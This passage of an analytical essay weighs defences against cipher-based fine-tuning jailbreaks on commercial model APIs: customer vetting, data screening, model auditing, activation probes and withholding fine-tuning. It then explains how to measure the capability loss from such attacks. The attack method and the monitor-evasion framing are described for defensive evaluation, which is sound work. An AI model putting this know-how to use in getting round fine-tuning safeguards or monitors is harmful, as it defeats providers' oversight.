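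Companies already vet customers for some sensitive uses. Google sells a version of Gemini 4 for defensive cybersecurity only to organisations it has approved, and Google Cloud is previewing a similar verification programme for Claude. Vetting is hardest on small customers with no track record. In *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone building a real-time interview product asks for access to fine-tuning of a small Gemini model after reaching the limits of prompting. There is little reason to think such a person is dangerous, but checking takes staff time that a company may not spend on a small account. Vetting also doesn't stop an approved customer who turns malicious, or someone who steals an approved customer's account.

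Screening the uploaded data keeps the service open to everyone, but it doesn't stop a cipher attack, and its errors can frustrate customers. One customer who replied to *Fine-tuning blocked* complains of spending time and money on a dataset that was rejected a month later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset had produced a model that passed OpenAI's tests, but later produced one that failed with the same settings. A reply didn't assign blame but said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a repeat. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails because its filter found harmful content.

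Auditing the finished model suits the threat better, although an agent that catches 56% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate will mostly flag innocent customers. If the company sends flagged jobs to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them, an honest customer loses some time, and some privacy because the reviewer has to look at the training data. Most businesses could probably tolerate this, but a hospital or a law firm might not be able to.

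Monitoring activations causes the fewest refusals for customers and costs them the least money. In Anthropic's current system, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic reports that this system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for its first version. Probes for customers' fine-tuned models might perform worse.

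The larger drawback is again the loss of privacy. Anthropic may keep and review customers' inputs and outputs for models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it earlier agreed not to retain them. Monitoring can at least allow penalties to be limited to the abuser. In November, Google Cloud introduced anonymised labels that let a business identify which of its users sent a request, so that the whole business need not be cut off because of one abuser.

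A company can prevent the attack on a model by not offering fine-tuning for it, but then every honest customer loses fine-tuning too. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer describes a production service built on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro. That model was due to shut down in June 2026, and the customer had no newer model to fine-tune in its place. Google made fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available five months after the planned shutdown date. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, an OpenAI customer says that prompting the model or giving it reference documents doesn't give a fictional character a consistent personality.

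Some of these customers will presumably fine-tune open-weight models instead, where nobody screens anything. Attackers can already do the same, so withholding an older model has almost no safety benefit. Withholding makes most sense for a company's newest and strongest model, and only until open-weight models catch up. At the current lag, that would mean a delay of several months, which would hurt customers, but much less than a permanent ban. For models on sale, monitoring activations and reviewing flagged jobs seem to offer the most protection for the inconvenience, as long as the company tests these defenses against attackers who know about them.

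### Measuring the cost before relying on it

A company that still wants to count the capability loss as protection should measure it on the model it plans to sell. Losses in the published experiments range from almost nothing to everything, and a figure from GPT-4 or Llama is weak evidence about a model trained differently. The company should also test the fine-tuned model in English, because a more careful attacker would avoid any loss caused by clumsy training.

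The test has to represent a competent attack. A weak attempt would overstate the capability loss and make the company look safer than it is, so the people running the test have an incentive to stop early. They should train the model extensively on the cipher, since GPT-4 gained 13 points from ten times as much cipher training, and try several encodings and ways of asking. The relevant result is the smallest capability loss among the attacks that get past the company's monitors. Results from an independent team paid to preserve as much capability as possible would be more convincing than results from the company's own staff.

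The questions should be hard enough to use the model's full capacity, and they should require reasoning and written answers. The company should also include long tasks in which the plans, notes and instructions all stay in cipher, and report how often the agent slipped into plain text. It should give the same tasks and tools to the best open-weight model with its refusals removed.

Small tests can't reliably detect small differences in capability. A company would need about 850 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 76% and 70% in the first row of the example, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer if it compared the two models question by question. The agent experiment by Zhu and colleagues used 30 tasks for each jailbreak.

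The company should then compare the lowest plausible loss, rather than the best estimate, with the break-even loss. If it measured a loss of 18%, give or take six points, the true loss could be as low as 12%. That is below the 12.5% break-even loss for hard questions in the example, so the company couldn't be sure that the cipher would make its model a worse choice than the open-weight one. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever it offered a stronger model or someone published a better way to train a model in cipher.
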